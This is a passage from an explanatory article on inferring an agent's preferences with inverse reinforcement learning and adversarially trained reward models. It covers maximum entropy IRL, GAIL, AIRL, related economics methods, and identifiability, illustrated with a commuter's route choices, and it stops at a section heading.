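# Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour with adversarially trained reward models

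## What an observer infers: policies, rewards, preferences and tendencies

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent, such as a person, animal, robot or piece of software, is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The observer knows the situations the agent met and the actions it took, and looks for a reward function, a scoring of situations and actions, that would explain those actions. Since about 2016, researchers have often trained a reward model adversarially against a policy that imitates the agent, until a classifier can no longer tell the policy's behaviour from the agent's. They then treat the trained reward model as an account of what the agent wants.

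An observer usually wants to know both what an agent wants and what it will do next, and a good answer to one question may not be a good answer to the other. Suppose a neighbour records a woman's route to work for twenty working days, and she takes the river road eighteen times and the ring road twice. The neighbour can predict tomorrow's route quite well from this tally alone, without knowing why she favours the river road. But the tally is much less useful if the council closes that road.

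### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical frame for such a record is the Markov decision process (MDP). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, build it from these parts:

- The states are the situations the agent can be in. For the commuter a state is the junction she has reached, together with anything else that bears on the drive, such as the time.
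- The actions are what she can do in each state: turn left, turn right, carry on.
- The dynamics, written p(s′|s,a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Turning onto the river road at eight usually leads to a clear bridge and now and then to a queue.
- The reward, r(s,a), is a number for taking action a in state s. Hers might be minus the minutes spent, plus something for a pleasant view.
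- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight a reward loses with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. Anything from the past that still matters, such as how much fuel is left, has to be part of the state.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the process, such as one morning's drive for the commuter. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. At the junction near her home, the commuter's policy might give the river road a probability of 0.9 and the ring road 0.1. Anyone who has her whole policy and the dynamics can simulate any number of her mornings without knowing what she wants.

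The value of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards, and the advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose the river road takes 20 minutes, the ring road takes 24, and the commuter cares only about travel time. If she always picks the faster road, and we ignore discounting over so short a trip, the value of being at the junction is −20. The river road has an advantage of 0 and the ring road has an advantage of −4. An action that isn't rewarding in itself can still have a high advantage because of where it leads, such as a left turn that leads to the bridge.

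### Choosing better actions more often

A strictly optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q in every state, and barring exact ties there is only one such action. Rawat and Rust point out that people in the same recorded state make different choices, and that a model of strict optimisers gives some of those choices a probability of zero. Under such a model, the commuter's two mornings on the ring road would rule out every reward function that makes the river road better, and her eighteen mornings on the river road would rule out every one that makes it worse. This would leave only reward functions under which the two roads are exactly equal.

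Real drivers' choices are even messier. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites an earlier study of 2,517 routes driven by 102 people, in which only 35 per cent of the routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. The paper also reports a survey in which 21 students chose among marked routes between familiar places under six conditions, including rush hour and fresh snow. For one pair of endpoints, only six students stuck with their first choice under all six conditions, and no route was chosen by more than eight students under any condition. An observer who records the time and the weather can include some of the causes of this variation in the state, but the rest of the variation comes from influences that nobody recorded.

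The soft-optimal policy allows for such behaviour. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its long-run value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b open to the agent, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. As σ approaches zero, the probability of the best action approaches 1, and as σ grows, the choice becomes close to uniformly random. With the commuter's 20 and 24 minutes and σ = 2, the odds in favour of the river road are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the commuter takes it on about 88 per cent of mornings. Under this rule the agent rarely chooses actions much worse than the best one but often chooses actions that are only slightly worse, which is a fair first description of someone sensible but fallible. It is still an assumption, and it fails for a driver who goes the wrong way every morning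 because of a badly placed sign.

In the soft version, the value of a state is V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ), and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected soft value of the next state. The commuter's V is now about −19.75, slightly better than her best single route. One can read the extra 0.25 as the benefit of having the ring road available on the occasional morning when she has a private reason to use it. Taking logarithms of the choice formula gives A(s,a) = σ log π(a|s), so an observer who knows σ can compute the commuter's advantages from her choice frequencies. They are −0.25 for the river road and −4.25 for the ring road, which differ by four minutes, as expected.

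*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example that shows why every step of the calculation has to use soft values. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. If the formula uses ordinary values, the two possible first turns look equally good and each gets half the probability, so the route that doesn't share its first turn gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. With soft values, the value of the shared turn rises by σ log 2, which makes it twice as probable as the other turn, so each route gets a third.

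Occasional lapses also carry information. If the commuter had taken the river road on all twenty mornings, the neighbour would know that it suited her better but have little idea by how much. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves the extreme case with a two-state problem in which one action is best whatever the value of an unknown reward parameter. Strictly rational choices then reveal nothing about the parameter, while soft-optimal choices, whose probabilities vary with it, reveal it completely. The proof also gives changed dynamics under which the best policy depends on the parameter.

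### Why an observer wants more than a copy

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it. Ng and Russell defined IRL as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". They meant it for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also saw that many reward functions fit any one policy, which limits what an observer can infer from a recovered reward.

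An observer who only needs to predict behaviour in familiar conditions can skip the reward and copy the policy, either by counting choices or by fitting a classifier from states to actions. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning. The copy works as long as the roads and traffic stay the same. But each probability in it depends on both what the commuter wants and what the road network is like, so when the council puts a toll on the ring road, the neighbour cannot work out from the tally which probabilities to change, or by how much. *Human irrationality* notes that the same problem arises when engineers want to transfer a demonstrated skill to a robot with different dynamics.

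A reward function is supposed to separate what a driver wants from the dynamics of the town she drives in. Given her reward, the new dynamics and the choice formula, the observer can recompute her policy for a town she has never driven in. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy a "less portable representation" than a reward. Ng and Russell went further and called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

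In an early large test, Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They treated the road network as an MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states. Their reward was a weighted sum of 22 features of a route, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They adjusted the weights until the model's routes contained, on average, as much of each feature as the drivers' routes did. Because the weights are for features rather than particular streets, they also apply to streets that no driver in the data had used. Ziebart and colleagues explain that if a road becomes congested, its reward falls and the alternatives become more probable, and no other road's reward has to change.

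On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. For a model that always predicted the fastest route, the figure was 72.4 per cent. This is decent evidence that taxi drivers consider more than time when choosing a route, but it doesn't test the claim about unfamiliar roads, because the trips came from the same pool of drivers and the same city as the training data.

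Interest in using IRL to infer intentions extends well beyond traffic. Evans and a co-author note on the Alignment Forum that Russell in particular has proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

### One route, several explanations

Calling a recovered reward function a preference is a further step. A preference is a ranking of outcomes that explains an agent's actions and stays the same when the means of reaching those outcomes change. The commuter prefers a short journey if she chooses the short journey whether it is by road, bus or ferry. The definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything, so it can also apply to a robot.

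A tendency is a regularity in what an agent does over a stated range of situations, whatever its cause. For example, a driver might take the river road rather than the ring road on nine in ten weekdays when both are open. This is a tendency whether she loves the river, dreads the ring road or has never thought about the choice.

Several things besides preference can produce the tendency, and they correspond to different parts of the MDP. Ability determines which actions are open to her. If she cannot cope with merging into fast traffic, the ring road is hardly an option. Belief is her own version of the dynamics, which may differ from the true one. Habit here means a policy that runs without comparing outcomes, as when she turns left because she turned left yesterday. While both roads are open, all of these can produce the same record of behaviour, and an observer needs something like a closure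 to distinguish them.

| Why she takes the river road | When the council closes it | When it reopens |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the shortest drive, and it is the shortest | She takes the next quickest way, the ring road | She goes back to the river road |
| She likes to drive beside water | She takes the slow lane along the far bank | She goes back |
| She cannot manage fast traffic | She threads through side streets or catches the bus | She goes back, unless she has had driving lessons |
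| She wrongly believes the ring road is slower | She tries the ring road for want of anything better and finds it quick | She stays on the ring road |
| Habit | She drives up to the barrier, though she has seen the notice | She goes back, whatever she learnt meanwhile |

The neighbour cannot predict the middle column from the tendency alone, because the notes include no morning when the road was closed. Observing one closure is also not enough to distinguish the woman who wants the shortest drive from the woman with the false belief, because both take the ring road the next day. The neighbour can tell them apart only when the road reopens.

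Evans and his co-author describe the aim of IRL as inferring the preferences and beliefs behind an agent's actions. Many methods, however, fix the beliefs in advance. Rawat and Rust observe that methods which learn directly from recorded transitions, without a separate model of the dynamics, implicitly assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer who makes that assumption about the commuter with the false belief will find a reward function that fits her record very well but wrongly includes a dislike of ring roads.

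### The same problem in economics

Economists have worked on this inference for longer than IRL researchers. In revealed preference theory, a person's choices among the available options are evidence of how she ranks them. Dynamic discrete choice models apply this idea to decisions made over time, where today's choice affects tomorrow's options. Rawat and Rust date this literature to the 1980s, over a decade before IRL, and show that both fields arrive at the same soft-optimal formula.

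Economists and IRL researchers reach this choice formula from different assumptions. Economists assume the agent is strictly optimal and picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a private circumstance that she can see and the observer cannot, such as a parcel to drop off near the ring road. If these private terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail) with scale σ, averaging over them yields exactly the formula above. IRL researchers instead add to the reward σ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and the policy that maximises the total has the same form. Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear why a person should care how random her own policy is. Observed choices cannot distinguish the two accounts, because each choice has the same probability under both. But the accounts explain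 the commuter's two trips round the ring road differently, either as good decisions given her private circumstances or as the result of a taste for variety.

The choice between copying a policy and inferring a reward has a counterpart in economics, where "reduced-form" models summarise behaviour and "structural" models try to recover the preferences and beliefs behind it. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has changed so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such forecasts depend on the recovered preferences and on assumptions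 that Rawat and Rust concede are hard to verify.

Adversarial training produces a reward function that accounts for a record of an agent's behaviour. Observers still have to find out what the function represents, in which changed circumstances it still predicts what the agent does, and when it will lead them to attribute aims to the agent that it never had.

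## How an adversarial reward model is trained

An observer searching for a reward function by computer needs a number that measures how well a candidate reward explains the recorded behaviour, and a way to improve that number. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008 onwards, provides both. The calculation is easy for a few roads but infeasible for a walking robot, and adversarial methods grew out of attempts to avoid it.

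### Matching what the agent collects

As in the taxi study, the reward is a weighted sum of features φ with weights θ, r_θ(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). The observer looks for a policy that matches the agent's average total of each feature. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the agent's true reward is some weighted sum of these features, any policy with the same feature totals earns the same true reward, even though the observer doesn't know the weights.

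Many policies can share the same totals. Ziebart's principle is to choose the one with the highest causal entropy,

H(π) = E_π[ −Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) ]

which is the policy that spreads its choices most evenly while still matching the record. The principle is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which deals with very large populations of interacting agents, describes the result as "the least biased explanation of the data".

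"Causal" means that the entropy measures only the randomness in the agent's own choices, each conditioned on what has happened so far. The entropy of whole trajectories would also include the randomness of the world, and Gleave and Toyer show that maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Under such a model, the commuter would be more likely to cross a bridge just because its queues were unpredictable.

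To solve the problem, the observer attaches a Lagrange multiplier, a kind of price, to each matching constraint. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights θ, and the policy turns out to be the soft-optimal policy for that reward, with σ set to 1. (The adversarial literature nearly always measures rewards in units of σ, and the formulas below do the same.)

The observer can reach the same weights by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. Where actions have certain outcomes, and leaving discounting aside, the model gives a trajectory τ the probability exp(r_θ(τ))/Z. Here r_θ(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(r_θ(τ)) over every possible trajectory. The average log-likelihood and its gradient are

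L(θ) = E_demos[r_θ(τ)] − log Z

∇L(θ) = E_demos[∇r_θ(τ)] − E_model[∇r_θ(τ)]

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r_θ(τ) is the trajectory's feature totals. The gradient is therefore the agent's average feature totals minus the model's, and is zero when the two match. The gradient has the same form when outcomes are uncertain, provided the model's average is computed under the soft-optimal policy.

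Suppose the commuter's reward is −θ for each minute of driving, and her drives averaged 20.4 minutes over twenty mornings. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts that she takes the river road 73 per cent of the time and averages 21.1 minutes. This is longer than her actual average, so the gradient raises θ. The search stops at about θ = 0.55, where the model predicts that she takes the river road on 90 per cent of mornings and the predicted average matches her actual 20.4 minutes.

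The observer computes the agent's average only once, because it never changes, but must recompute the model's average after every adjustment of θ. Each new reward has a new soft-optimal policy, and finding that policy means solving the whole control problem again. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep through the value equations takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, for |A| actions and |S| states, and a solution takes many sweeps. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities in the state, so a robot arm with ten joint angles, each divided into only 20 steps, has about ten trillion states. The calculation also requires the dynamics, which the observer may not know.

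Even when the search succeeds, it returns a single reward function. Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every reward function compatible with the demonstrations, which would suit a cautious observer better. But Gleave and Toyer note that researchers had so far demonstrated it only in fairly simple settings, such as small MDPs.

### Sampling from a policy instead of solving for one

*Guided Cost Learning* (2016) avoids the repeated solution by estimating Z from samples. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, describe the method as follows, though they write in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The observer draws trajectories from some sampling policy with known probabilities q(τ), and corrects for the choice of sampler by dividing:

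Z = E_{τ∼q}[ exp(r_θ(τ)) / q(τ) ]

This holds for any sampler that gives every trajectory some probability, but some samplers give much more accurate estimates than others. With θ = 0.55 and the commuter's reward for the river road set to 0, the ring road's four extra minutes give it a reward of −2.2. The exponentials are 1 and 0.11, so Z is 1.11. If the sampler takes each road half the time, dividing each exponential by its road's probability gives 2 and 0.22, which average to 1.11 but are each far from it. If the sampler takes the river road nine times in ten, the values are 1/0.9 and 0.11/0.1, which both equal 1.11, so a single sample is enough to estimate Z correctly.

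The ideal sampler is thus the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which is the very thing the observer wanted to avoid computing. But the sampler doesn't have to be ideal, since the division corrects its errors. A policy that was nearly right for the last reward will be nearly right for a slightly different one, so the observer can improve it a little after each change of reward and never solve the problem from scratch. The improvement step trains the sampler to maximise expected reward plus entropy:

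maximise over q:  E_{τ∼q}[ r_θ(τ) − log q(τ) ]

The observer can run the sampling policy and record what happens, so this procedure doesn't require a formula for the dynamics. But the policy needs an environment to run in, which for a robot can be a simulator. An observer studying a person has to build a model of her surroundings in which a copy of her can act.

Guided cost learning can go badly wrong when the sampler rarely produces trajectories with high reward under the model, because a few samples with enormous weights then dominate the estimate. Finn and colleagues explain that the remedy is to take half the sample from the demonstrations, which have high reward under any candidate reward model that fits them.

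### A discriminator with the reward inside it

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in 2014. It consists of two models trained against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and artificial examples and estimates the probability D that each is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and making the generator's output harder to classify.

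For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is D(τ) = p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)), where p is the probability of the example under the real data and q its probability under the generator. An ordinary GAN discriminator has to learn this ratio as a whole, because nobody can calculate q for a picture. Finn and colleagues pointed out that in imitation the generator is a policy, whose action probabilities the observer knows. Only p remains to be learned, and maximum entropy IRL already has a formula for it. Writing f(τ) for r_θ(τ) − log Z gives

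D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + q(τ))

Both p and q include the environment's transition probabilities, which are the same in each and cancel. The log-odds of this discriminator, log D − log(1 − D), equal f − log q, so it is an ordinary logistic classifier with a known quantity, log q, subtracted from its input. Because of this subtraction, the correct f is log p for any policy and doesn't change as the policy improves. Finn and colleagues suggest that this may make training more stable.

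They then prove that training such a network is equivalent to sampling-based maximum entropy IRL. The value of Z that makes the discriminator most accurate is the sampling estimate from guided cost learning. With that Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss equals the gradient of the IRL objective, provided the sampling weights are held constant while differentiating. The generator's loss equals the sampler's loss, apart from a constant.

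Since the policy's probabilities are known, one could also fit it to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. Finn and colleagues argue that the two methods give different results when the policy is too simple to reproduce everything in the data. Maximum likelihood then spreads the policy's probability across all the kinds of behaviour in the demonstrations and the implausible behaviour between them, whereas adversarial training concentrates it on a narrower range of behaviour that looks realistic. An adversarially trained copy of the commuter may therefore get her usual mornings right and leave out the unusual ones.

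### GAIL: matching behaviour without recovering a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had arrived at a similar algorithm a few months earlier by a different route. Their method, known as GAIL, aims only at the policy. They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure,

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

which is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to be in state s and take action a. The expected return of a policy is then a simple sum, Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a), for any reward whatever. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a copy that matches the agent's occupancy measure everywhere is the agent's policy. Matching features is a weaker demand, since it fixes only certain averages of ρ.

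Ho and Ermon prove that IRL with no restriction on the reward function is the dual of a matching problem. The observer looks for the policy of highest entropy whose ρ equals the agent's at every state and action, and the rewards are the multipliers on those equalities. With real data, exact matching is a bad idea. A finite record omits most states and actions, and the copy would have to avoid all of them. The authors therefore replaced the equalities with a penalty, which they chose so that the problem becomes

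min over π, max over D:  E_agent[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

Here D is always the probability that a state and action came from the observed agent; Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round. The solution is a saddle point, where no change of D raises the expression and no change of π lowers it. With the best D, the two logarithmic terms sum to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, minus 2 log 2. This divergence adds up how far each distribution is from the average of the two, and it is zero only when they are identical.

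Suppose the commuter takes the river road on 90 per cent of mornings, while the copy still takes each road half the time. The best classifier gives a river-road trip a 0.64 probability (0.9/1.4) of being hers, and a ring-road trip 0.17 (0.1/0.6). The two terms add up to −1.18. If the copy matched her, D would be 0.5 for both roads and the terms would add up to −1.39. The divergence is the difference between these totals, about 0.20.

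The equivalence holds if the discriminator can be any function. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitating several agents at once, restates it with the same condition, because the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped only if the discriminator is unrestricted. A neural network of fixed size can't represent every function, so in practice the theorem describes the algorithm's goal, which training may not reach.

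Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, against behavioural cloning (fitting a classifier from states to actions) and two feature-matching methods. Cloning is known to compound errors, because a small mistake takes the copy to a state that the record doesn't cover, where it makes a larger one. On the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got past 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a task with a simple arm. GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as it had taken to train the demonstrator from the true reward. On every task except Reacher, the experiments set λ to zero, which removed the entropy term on which the link with IRL depends.

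Once GAIL has succeeded, its discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input. Fu and colleagues say the discriminator therefore cannot serve as a reward function.

### AIRL, line by line

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, combines GAIL's attention to single steps with the structured discriminator of Finn and colleagues. Its discriminator judges one transition at a time:

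D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g and h are two functions with adjustable parameters. The design intends g to become the reward, while h takes up reward shaping, the part of f that depends on how promising each state is. The observer starts with a set of demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, and then repeats four steps:

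1. Collect trajectories by running the current policy in the environment.
2. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to separate the agent's transitions from the policy's, which adjusts g and h.
3. Set the reward for each transition to r̂ = log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

The formula in step 3 simplifies, because D and 1 − D have the same denominator:

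log D = f − log(exp f + π)

log(1 − D) = log π − log(exp f + π)

r̂ = f − log π(a|s)

Summing r̂ along each trajectory and averaging over trajectories gives the policy's expected total of f plus its entropy. Step 4 therefore trains the policy towards soft-optimal behaviour with f as the reward, just as guided cost learning trains its sampler. The paper's background section prints r̂ with the opposite sign, which would reward the policy for being easy to detect, but its algorithm and appendix use the sign given here. The error probably comes from the expression log(1 − D) − log D in Finn and colleagues' work, where it is correctly used as a loss for the generator to minimise.

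Suppose the copy takes each road half the time at the commuter's junction, and the classifier is the best possible. Then r̂ is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for the river road and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for the ring road, so the copy shifts towards the river road. When it takes that road on 90 per cent of mornings, r̂ is zero for both roads and the copy can't increase its reward by changing further. But f is still −0.11 for the river road and −2.30 for the ring road, a difference of 2.2, which is the same as the maximum-likelihood result for four extra minutes. This is why the observer has a reward function at the end of training with AIRL but not with GAIL.

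The argument that the discriminator's training follows the likelihood gradient has a gap. The true gradient weights each state and action by how often the soft-optimal policy for the current reward would visit it. The discriminator's gradient uses how often the current policy visits the state, multiplied by exp f. Fu and colleagues write that the two expressions agree when the policy already maximises its objective for the current reward. Strictly, f must also be an advantage function already, because a soft-optimal policy chooses actions with probability exp A(s,a), which equals exp f only in that case.

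In practice, the policy takes a limited step after each round of classification, so the condition fails for most of training. The rewards learned during that time only roughly approximate what maximum likelihood would give. If the policy comes to equal the agent's and the discriminator is optimal, however, D is 0.5 everywhere, so exp f equals the agent's action probability and f equals its advantage. The derivation doesn't show that training reaches this point.

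A discriminator trained only against the latest policy gets no training signal to keep penalising mistakes that only earlier policies made. Fu and colleagues found that the final reward could lose these penalties, which made it hard to train a new policy on that reward from scratch. To reduce the problem, they also trained the discriminator on samples from the policies of the previous 20 iterations.

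### How well the copies perform

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL and with the trajectory-level discriminator of Finn and colleagues, which, as far as Fu's team knew, nobody had yet tried in practice. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the task's true reward. The scores below are means over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
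|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

On Ant, a four-legged walker, GAIL did somewhat better than AIRL, while on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, AIRL did better. The paper describes the difference between the methods as negligible, which seems fair with five runs and no consistent winner. The trajectory-level method failed on every task except the pendulum. Whole trajectories are long and detailed, and 50 of them are few enough for a discriminator to memorize their peculiarities, after which it gives the policy little useful guidance. Judging single steps turns the same 50 demonstrations into many thousands of examples.

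Fu and colleagues restrict the reward to depend on the state alone when they want to transfer it to a new environment. This restriction lowered the score only slightly on Pendulum and Swimmer but halved it on Half-Cheetah. These results also provide little evidence about whether the learned rewards are right, because the scores measure how the copying policies perform in the environment where they trained. Fu and colleagues compare this to "testing on the training set". The demonstrators were also policies optimised for a known reward, so the assumption that the agent is pursuing a reward was close to true by construction.

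### What the discriminator picks out

Ziebart and colleagues had to decide in advance which 22 features of a taxi route might matter. A discriminator takes over much of that decision, and a result from econometrics helps clarify how this works. Economists often fit a model of behaviour by the simulated method of moments. They choose some averages of the data, such as the mean savings of 80-year-olds, and adjust the model until its simulated people have the same averages. Matching an agent's features is the same procedure. Choosing too few averages discards information, and choosing too many makes the estimates unreliable in samples of realistic size.

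Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, simulate data from the model at some parameter values, train a classifier to tell simulated observations from real ones, and look for the parameter values at which the trained classifier does worst. They prove that if the classifier is a plain logistic regression, this is equivalent in large samples to matching averages of its inputs with the best possible weights. If the classifier is the ideal one, the result is the maximum likelihood estimate. A sufficiently rich neural network comes close to the ideal classifier. In effect, it finds the averages that best distinguish real behaviour from simulated behaviour, and when the model is correct, the estimate is as precise in large samples as maximum likelihood, apart from simulation noise.

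That noise can make the estimate less precise. In a test problem with 300 real and 300 simulated observations, the theoretical standard deviation was 2.45 for the adversarial estimate and 1.73 for maximum likelihood (both scaled by the square root of the sample size). With 3,000 simulated observations, the measured figure for the adversarial estimate was 2.00.

Kaji and colleagues used the method to study why retired people hold on to their savings. Retired people may do so because they might live a long time, because they might face large medical bills, or because they want to leave money to their heirs. All three motives lead to slow spending. They ran the estimation with inputs similar to those of an earlier study, and again with gender and changes in health added. They concluded that wanting to leave a bequest is an important reason for saving at every level of wealth. They also found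 suggestive evidence that unexpected changes in health help identify this motive, plausibly because such changes alter how long people expect to need their money. Even a powerful classifier could not have used this information unless health records were among its inputs.

The precision guarantee doesn't extend to AIRL. In the economists' method, the preferences are a handful of parameters in the generator, and the researcher retrains the classifier from scratch for each set of parameters to measure how closely the simulated data match the real data. AIRL puts the preferences in the discriminator, as a neural network or another flexible function, and updates the generator and discriminator a little at a time. Both methods return an answer even when the model of behaviour is wrong. Kaji and colleagues show that their estimate then approaches the parameters whose simulated data are closest to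 the real data in Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the researcher can't tell from the estimate alone that no parameters fit.

### Shorter loops, and no loop

Later researchers have mostly worked on the alternation between discriminator and policy, which is slow and can be unstable. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) respond to complaints that AIRL imitates poorly. They attribute this partly to discriminator overfitting, and update the policy several times after each round of discriminator training. They also replace Fu and colleagues' policy optimiser with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience and includes an entropy bonus. They report much more efficient imitation, but recommend a different optimiser when the reward has to work in a new environment.

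*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys other changes to the loop. Maximum-Likelihood IRL drops the classifier and alternates small steps on the reward with small steps on the policy. IQ-Learn learns the long-run values Q directly, and the reward is implicit in them. PIRO (2025) limits how much the reward can change in one update. DRAIL and DIFO keep the adversarial game but build the discriminator from a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

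Chen and colleagues remove the loop. They first train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations, which learns to turn random noise into the agent's actions by removing the noise in small steps. To do this, it has to learn which way to move a slightly wrong action to make it more like the agent's. That direction is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal agent, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and V doesn't depend on the action, so the gradient of log π is also the gradient of Q. An observer can therefore get the gradient of the agent's long-run values from a model of its behaviour, without training a rival policy for comparison.

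Three stages follow, and each runs once. The first fits a function Q that has the right slopes and is also required to score demonstrated actions higher than slightly altered ones, then computes V from Q. The slopes don't determine the overall level of Q in each state, so the second stage chooses a level for every state. It sets the value to zero where an episode has ended and otherwise favours levels that keep the implied rewards small. The third stage computes the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′) and fits a network to the results.

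On six simulated tasks the method took between 0.4 and 1.9 hours, including the time to train the diffusion policy. AIRL took 1.4 hours on the smallest maze and 9.6 on a kitchen task, where the new method took 1.9. Chen and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true ones on the same states and actions. The average correlation was 0.77 for their method and 0.66 for AIRL, and the average rank correlation was 0.85 for their method and 0.74 for AIRL. Chen and colleagues made these comparisons themselves, on tasks that have a true reward to check against.

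Dropping the loop also has drawbacks. The results got worse with half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the first stage learns about Q only near the actions that the agent took. The method as described also needs actions that can vary continuously, such as the force on a joint. It doesn't fit the commuter's choice at a junction, because a left turn can't be varied slightly. The method's designers also chose to favour small rewards in the second stage, and where the demonstrations leave the level of Q open, that choice helps determine which reward the observer infers.

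## What the trained reward represents

When adversarial training succeeds, the observer has a policy that behaves like the agent and a reward function under which that behaviour is soft-optimal. Many other reward functions also fit the behaviour. Some differ from the agent's own only by a constant added everywhere, which doesn't affect its choices. Others fit just as well but would lead to quite different behaviour if the world changed slightly. Researchers call a reward identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine it, usually up to an added constant.

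### A reward that fits any behaviour

Consider an agent that moves between three rooms. In the first room, S, the left door leads to room G and the right door to room W. G and W have two doors each, and all four lead back to S. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it begins in G and 0 for every other step. Its discount factor is 0.9, and it is soft-optimal with σ = 1. (The example adapts one that Fu and colleagues use in a proof.)

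In G and W the agent uses each door half the time, since both doors lead to the same place. Being in G is worth exactly 1 more than being in W, because what happens next is the same from either room. From S, one step earlier, the difference is 0.9. The odds in favour of the left door are therefore e^0.9 to 1, or about 2.46 to 1, so the agent goes left with probability 0.711.

Now suppose an observer has watched for so long that the recorded frequencies match these probabilities exactly. The observer could simply take the logarithm of the policy and call it the reward:

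| Room | Action | log π(a\|s) |
|---|---|---|
| S | left door | −0.341 |
| S | right door | −1.241 |
| G | either door | −0.693 |
| W | either door | −0.693 |

This reward fits perfectly. If every room has a value of 0, the exponentials of the Q-values in a room are just the action probabilities, which add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So the values are all 0, as assumed, and the agent chooses each action with the probability that the observer recorded. The same construction works for any policy that gives every action some probability, even if the agent picks doors out of superstition. Rawat and Rust call it a "trivial estimator". Here it makes G and W equally good and attributes the agent's whole preference to the left door.

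### Reward shaping

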